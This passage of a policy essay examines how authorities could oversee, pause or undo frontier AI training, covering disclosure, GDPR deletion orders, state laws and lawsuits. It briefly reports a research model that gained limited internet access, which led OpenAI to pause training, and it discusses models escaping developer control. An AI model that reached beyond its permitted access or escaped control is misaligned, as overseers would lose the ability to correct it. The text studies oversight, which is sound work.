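At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to assess the risks of their frontier models, including "before and during training" as appropriate. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, proposes what they could disclose before training. The list includes the expected dates, computing power, a description of the data, expected abilities, security measures, and who will test the model and for how long. Companies already hold this information, so Belfield expects the extra burden to be small. Details that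 would help attackers or reveal sensitive business plans could go only to the government.

An authority could also check these figures against one another. If a developer plans to use far more data and computing power than it used for its last model but predicts that the new model will be barely better, the authority could ask why.

Forecasts can still be wrong, so Belfield also wants developers to monitor abilities and risks during the run. Kierans and colleagues argue that auditing should start at the earliest stages, because a model could be stolen or escape control before any customer has used it. They also warn that companies may use their best models internally for long periods, out of regulators' sight, to speed up their own research.

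| Checkpoint | What the developer can know | What an authority could decide |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Data, computing power, security, a forecast of abilities | Whether the run may start, and under which plan |
| During training | Test results from partly trained versions | Whether to continue, pause or change the run |
| Before staff use the model | Many of its abilities, from tests in isolation | Whether it may have internet access or do research |
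| Before release | Results of longer tests, and how well safeguards work | Who may use it, and for what |
| After release | Actual misuse and accidents | Whether to restrict or withdraw it |

Pausing a training run for review is practical because developers regularly save copies of the partly trained model and can resume from them. A pause therefore delays the run without destroying the work already done. If the computers cost €5 million a day, a two-week pause would cost €70 million with them idle, and less if the developer could use them for something else. An authority could weigh this sum against what two weeks of testing might reveal.

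Tests at this stage can miss abilities that appear only after later training teaches the model to follow instructions and use tools. Testers would have to give a saved copy of the model some of that later training before they could trust a reassuring result.

Waiting until after release and relying on lawsuits is much riskier, though liability does give developers a reason to be careful. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. The court found the owner negligent, even though few tugs carried radios, because a radio was cheap compared with the cargo lost for lack of one. A court could similarly find a developer negligent for skipping a cheap filter. But compensation works only if someone can pay it. US law caps the nuclear industry's liability for an accident at the insurance available to it, even though the damage can exceed that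 amount.

### Can a regulator undo a finished model?

Article 58 of the GDPR lets a regulator temporarily or permanently ban processing and order a company to erase data. According to the EDPB's 2024 opinion, if a developer trained a model unlawfully, the regulator can order the developer to erase the unlawful part of the dataset. If that is impossible, the regulator may order the developer to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both, provided the order is proportionate.

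To decide what is proportionate, the regulator may consider the risks to people, the seriousness of the violation and whether retraining would remedy it, the amount of data, and whether the measure is technically and financially feasible. Considering financial feasibility could favour the largest developers, since a frontier model costs far more to replace than a small one.

No regulator in the European cases described earlier ordered a developer to delete a general-purpose model. The United States has a precedent for smaller systems. A 2021 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission required the photo app Everalbum to delete the face-recognition models it had developed with its users' pictures.

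The EDPB also considers what happens when someone goes on to use an unlawfully trained model:

- *The developer uses it, and it still contains personal data.* The regulator decides case by case whether the later use is lawful. If the developer relies on legitimate interest, the original violation counts in the assessment.
- *Another company uses it, and it still contains personal data.* That company must have made an appropriate check of how the model came about, for instance whether a court or regulator has found a violation. The greater the risk, the more thorough the check.
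- *The developer has made it anonymous.* If using the model involves no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to that use, and the earlier violation does not make it unlawful. The regulator can still act against the original training.

The duty on other companies would transfer well to training runs. A bank that wanted to use a frontier model would have to ask whether the developer had a valid permit for it. Developers who skipped the assessment would then lose customers even if the authority was slow to act.

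Anonymisation has no easy equivalent for dangerous abilities. It can solve the data protection problem because the wrong lies in holding information about people, but a model that can help design a virus is dangerous even if it holds no personal data. The nearest equivalent would be to remove the ability, and the Board's standard for anonymity is a good template. Under that standard, the chance of extracting personal data must be insignificant, taking into account all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use. For a dangerous ability, those means would include retraining. In experiments by O'Brien and colleagues, it took much less retraining to undo safeguards added after training than to undo the effect of filtering the training data, so few developers could meet this standard by trying to remove the ability after training.

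*Unlearning*, which means making a trained model forget something, is difficult because training spreads what the model learns across many of its internal numbers, which also serve other purposes. The sure method is to train again without the unwanted material, which may cost as much as the original run.

Developers usually filter the output instead. Privacy World objects that a filter only hides the personal data, which stay in the model. If a regulator counts filters in the company's favour, the balancing test measures the company's effort rather than the effect on people. The objection is weaker for dangerous abilities, because most of that harm comes through what the model writes or does. A good filter protects the public from a model that would otherwise explain how to make a weapon, unless a thief copies the model and runs it without the filter.

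A deletion order also achieves less once a developer has published its model for download, because an authority can make the developer delete its own copy but cannot reach thousands of downloaded copies. To prevent those copies, the authority would have to act before publication.

### Laws, audits and OpenAI's autumn pause

American states have mostly chosen to require disclosure rather than permits. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) compares three of their laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. The penalty for a first violation is up to $1 million, which is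 less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company the law covers.

Illinois goes further by requiring independent audits every year from 2028. It is the first state to do so, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Auditors may find that a developer ignored its own safety framework. But a four-month run can begin and end between two annual audits, and the framework itself can allow a dangerous run. A developer can meet all these duties without having to show that it needed the model or that the model's benefits justified the risk.

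Federal commitments are voluntary. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), the White House accord of 29 September asks companies to commission outside safety checks and to track risks during training and deployment, but carries no sanctions. The accord at first had no timetable. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. The companies will therefore hire their auditors before the standards are settled. An auditor whom the developer pays and can replace also has a reason to be lenient.

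The clearest stop of 2026 came from a developer, OpenAI, which paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited access to the internet. This was separate from its August pause. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. It has introduced *safety cases*, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

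Stopping a run is thus technically easy, at least at OpenAI, but the company itself orders the halt and decides when to resume. A safety case is also narrower than the three-part test, because it must show that the risk is acceptable but need not show that a less dangerous model would have failed to serve the purpose.

Outside pressure may have contributed to the pause. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June over the safety of ChatGPT, and in September asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. Bot Mutiny, citing Reuters, reports that an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had paused after this filing. In its own account, OpenAI attributes the pause to the research model's internet access. Florida's motion was still pending in mid-November.

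### The lawsuit to block more capable models

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit organisations, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in a San Francisco court. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) asks for an order that no regulator can issue. EconoTimes reports that the order would stop the companies from developing or deploying systems more capable than their best ones on that date. The plaintiffs also want to bar AI systems from independently conducting or directing research into more capable models.

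Much of the plaintiffs' evidence comes from the defendants. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has put the risk that things go "really, really badly" at about 25%. The complaint also alleges that Anthropic warned investors, days before the suit, that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. It cites recent incidents too, including the July attack on Hugging Face, which it says OpenAI did not discover until days later. No ruling on these allegations had appeared by mid-November.

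California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits business practices that are "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent". In *Motors, Inc. v. Times Mirror Co.* (1980), a California appeals court set out one version of the unfairness test, in which the judge weighs the usefulness of a practice against the gravity of the harm to its victims. This is close to the balancing step, and a court that applied it to frontier training would have to compare capability gains with harms. Other California courts think the *Motors* test is too vague and require a link to a policy already laid down in legislation.

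It is unclear whether the plaintiffs rely on this version. Bot Mutiny lists five practices that the complaint calls unlawful, including the pursuit of superintelligence and the release of systems that can escape their developers' control. It also lists a public nuisance claim. The commentator Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, describes the case as resting on "unlawful and unfair business practices", but does not mention weighing usefulness against harm. The suit is therefore not yet good evidence that anyone has asked a court to apply a balancing test for unfairness to frontier AI.

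The nuisance claim could lead a court to make a similar comparison anyway. California courts treat an interference with public health or property as a public nuisance only if it is substantial and unreasonable, and they ask whether the gravity of the harm outweighs the social usefulness of the conduct. The companies could then cite medicines and mathematical proofs as benefits, while the plaintiffs could cite hacked databases and the risk of a pandemic as harms.

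A Californian judge would still apply a different test from the GDPR's. The plaintiffs would have to prove their case, whereas under the GDPR the controller has to justify its own conduct. The nuisance test also has no separate necessity step, although a judge might ask whether a company could have avoided the harm. And private plaintiffs must show that they themselves lost money or property. According to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026), the four groups say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with AI's dangers. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so the groups may meet this requirement, but they would meet it because of the effect on their own budgets, which has little to do with the danger to everyone else.

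The order they seek would set a fixed limit on capability, so it would forbid a slightly better medical model as well as a model much better at hacking. Somebody would have to decide what "more capable" means for systems that improve at some tasks and get worse at others. The order would also leave developers outside the five groups free to continue. Hetzscholdt thinks the evidence of real control problems is strong but the case for this particular order is much weaker, partly because developers can sometimes control a system they do not fully understand. Airlines and drug makers also work with systems that nobody can predict perfectly.

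Companies that slow down together also face a legal risk. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes a suit by AI users in two states, who allege that four developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, broke competition law when they publicly agreed to slow down. If that suit succeeded, companies could hardly agree on a joint pause by themselves. An order from a public authority binding them all would be much safer than a private agreement.

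### A stop order also has to be proportionate

An authority with the power to stop a training run would itself have to act proportionately. Mougán, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations*, examine this requirement for the tests that EU regulators demand of the most advanced models. The burden of a test must not clearly outweigh its benefit. There is no established method for deciding how much testing a regulator may demand, and Mougán and colleagues warn that without one the rules may protect people too little or burden developers too much.

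The principle would apply to orders to halt training as well as to demands for tests. Suppose tests of a checkpoint halfway through plan B, the run with filtered data, reveal much more virology knowledge than the developer predicted. The authority might consider three orders: stricter filtering for the rest of the run, a six-week pause for further tests, or a permanent ban. Stricter filtering is the mildest, but it would not remove what the model has already learned, so it is probably not equally effective. A pause would keep the danger from growing while testers find out how serious it is. The authority could hardly justify a permanent ban before it had the test results.

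Because of the word "clearly", a pause could be lawful even if its burden slightly exceeded its benefit. Regulators also have some discretion where the assessment is complex and a court could not easily repeat it in hindsight.

That discretion helps a regulator only if it has done the assessment. Luxembourg's regulator lost its €746 million fine against Amazon because it had not done one, although the court largely agreed with it about the violation. An authority could likewise be right that a training run was dangerous and still lose because it had not explained why a shorter pause would not be enough.

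A regulator that loses a case about a fine mostly loses time, since it can often assess the fine again. But if a court suspended a stop order on a training run while it heard the appeal, as the Rome court suspended OpenAI's fine, the developer could finish the model before the judges decided whether it should exist. A mistaken order that stayed in force for as long as the Amazon case has lasted would destroy the project. A law could let a first order stand for six weeks, require fresh evidence from the authority to renew it, and give a specialised court the same six weeks to rule on it.
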